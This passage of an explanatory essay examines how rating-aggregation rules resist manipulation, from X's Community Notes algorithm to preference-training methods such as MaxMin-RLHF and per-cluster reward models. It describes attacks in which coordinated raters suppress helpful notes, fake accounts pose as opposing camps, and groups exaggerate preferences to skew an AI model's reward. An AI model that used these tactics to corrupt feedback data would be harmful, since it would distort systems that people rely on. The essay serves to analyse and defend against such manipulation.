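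The strict standard keeps many good notes hidden. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3% of notes submitted up to January 2025 were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. They also ran X's published code on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were truly helpful. When 2,000 users each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a realistic pattern of ratings, in which most users rate few notes, it hid more than 40%, even though every user rated honestly.

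A minority can make this much worse. If about 12% of raters consistently gave low ratings to notes they recognized as helpful, the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes altogether, even if those raters didn't coordinate. The algorithm normally removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions, but the hostile raters had shifted the decisions enough to escape removal. Raters who coordinated against particular notes could suppress them if they made up 5–20% of the pool.

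Getting a bad note published takes more preparation, because it needs support from both sides. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes an attack in which the attackers' accounts first rate other notes so that the accounts appear to belong to opposing camps, then all support the target note. The algorithm counts this as agreement between people who normally disagree. The paper also reports that rating a note "not helpful" can raise its score.

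A simplified case shows how lowering a rating can raise a note's helpfulness. Suppose that two users, at positions 1 and 2, rate a note, and both ratings are 0.5 after μ and iᵤ are subtracted. The best-fitting line is flat, so the note's helpfulness, which is the line's value at position 0, is 0.5. If the rating from the user at position 2 drops to 0, the line slopes downward and its value at position 0 rises to 1. The algorithm treats the low rating as a sign that the note appeals to the other side.

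These findings come from simulations and mathematical analysis, so they show what attackers could do rather than what they have done. X and Meta use defenses beyond the core algorithm, including protection against groups that coordinate their ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X has tightened its rating thresholds and, since late 2025, used a second model to publish notes that have fewer ratings. There is some evidence that real contributors are biased toward rating and flagging content they disagree with. Nobody has formally stated what this kind of ranking guarantees, so designers have to find its weaknesses by testing.

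A developer could apply the same formula to preference training by estimating each rater's position and keeping only the part of an answer's score that doesn't depend on it. Sana and colleagues cite a related project from 2022, in which Bakker and colleagues tuned a model to write statements that people with diverse views would be likely to approve. This approach suits writing statements for a group to endorse, but someone asking for advice may be better served by a clear answer that half of the raters dislike.

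Scoring by agreement also changes who has influence. In the earlier example with 100 raters, ten people prefer answer A with probability 0.9, and the other 90 prefer it with probability 0.2. If the algorithm places these groups at equal distances from the center, it gives them equal influence, and A's score reflects 55% support even though only 27% of the raters' choices favor it. This could protect a mistreated minority, but it would also reward any small group that managed to look like one side of a major disagreement.

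### Keeping groups apart

Developers can also estimate each group's preferences separately and decide openly how to combine them. They could, for example, maximize the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose students get a benefit of 10 from an answer that mentions a grant and 0 from one that doesn't, while everyone else gets 4 if the answer mentions it and 5 if it doesn't. The worst-off group gets 4 with the mention and 0 without it, so the model mentions the grant, however few students there are.

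However, comparisons reveal only the difference between two answers' benefits, not their absolute levels. They would show that students gain 10 from the information and others lose 1. If the developer set both groups' benefit to 0 for the answer without the information, the worst-off group would get −1 with the information and 0 without it, so the model would leave it out. The result here depends on the choice of starting point.

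This approach also invites manipulation. MaxMin-RLHF, the second method that Kleine Buening and colleagues proved not to be strategyproof, maximizes the reward of the worst-off rater or group. A group can gain by acting as though it hates every answer except its favorite, because the method then gives priority to raising that group's reward. Being larger doesn't protect the other groups, since a group of 30 can count as much as a group of 30,000.

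If a developer trains several models, groups don't have to compete over a single one. Park and colleagues propose learning a reward model for each rater, or for each cluster of similar raters when individuals supply too little data. If a developer divided the data evenly among ten clusters, it would have only a tenth as much information about each cluster's particular tastes, even with shared features, so the typical sampling error would be about three times as large.

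Training a separate model for each cluster of users can limit an organized group's influence. If its members always vote the same way, they will probably form their own cluster and have little effect on anyone else's model. However, a mistake in assigning users to clusters could give someone answers that a hostile group had chosen. Wealthier people will also still get models that fit them better if they supply more feedback.

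Both approaches require someone to decide which groups count. A developer might divide people by country, religion, income or profession, and each choice would protect different minorities. A poor patient in a rich country might belong to a badly served minority if people are divided by income, but to a comfortable majority if they are divided by country. Even if an algorithm finds the clusters, the developer still has to choose how many it looks for.

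In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the public should make these decisions democratically, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts. They want the weights of different groups to vary between stages of development, and they count everyone affected by a system as having a stake in it. Advocacy groups or regulators might represent people on questions that are too technical for most of them. A democratic process would make the decisions more open, but a council would also need rules for choosing members and counting votes. An organized group that lost influence over individual ratings could try to win seats on the council instead.

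### How the rules compare

The table shows how well each rule works on its own against four threats. An organized minority here means real people who coordinate their votes, and an overbearing majority is one that gets its way even when a minority has much more to lose. Ordinary reward learning already gives some protection against such a majority because it favors compromises, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

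| Rule | Wealth | Fake accounts | Organized minority | Overbearing majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight proportional to stake | No protection | Strong | Weak if the group can buy or rent votes | Weak unless the minority is rich |
| Caps or square-root weights | Good only with identity checks | Rewards them | Weak if members spread stake among themselves | Weak |
| Quadratic voting with equal credits | Good if people can't buy credits | Needs identity checks | Weak if members trade votes | Some, because minorities can concentrate their credits |
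| Equal weight per person | Good | Needs identity checks | Weak where few others vote | Weak |
| Panel chosen by sortition | Good | Good if organizers verify members | Good with random invitations, weak with volunteers | Weak |
| Median of raters' values | Good if each person counts once | Needs identity checks | Limits exaggeration by groups smaller than half | Very weak |
| Agreement across groups | Good if each person counts once | Weak if accounts pose as opposing camps | Makes one-sided answers harder to promote but good ones easier to block | Strong for minorities that the system detects |
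| Worst-off group's reward | Good if wealth doesn't affect who counts as a group | Weak if fake raters can form a group | Weak if the group wins recognition | Strong for recognized groups |
| Separate models | Partial, because groups with more data get better models | Partial, if fakes stay in their own cluster | Good if users are matched correctly | Strong for groups with enough data |
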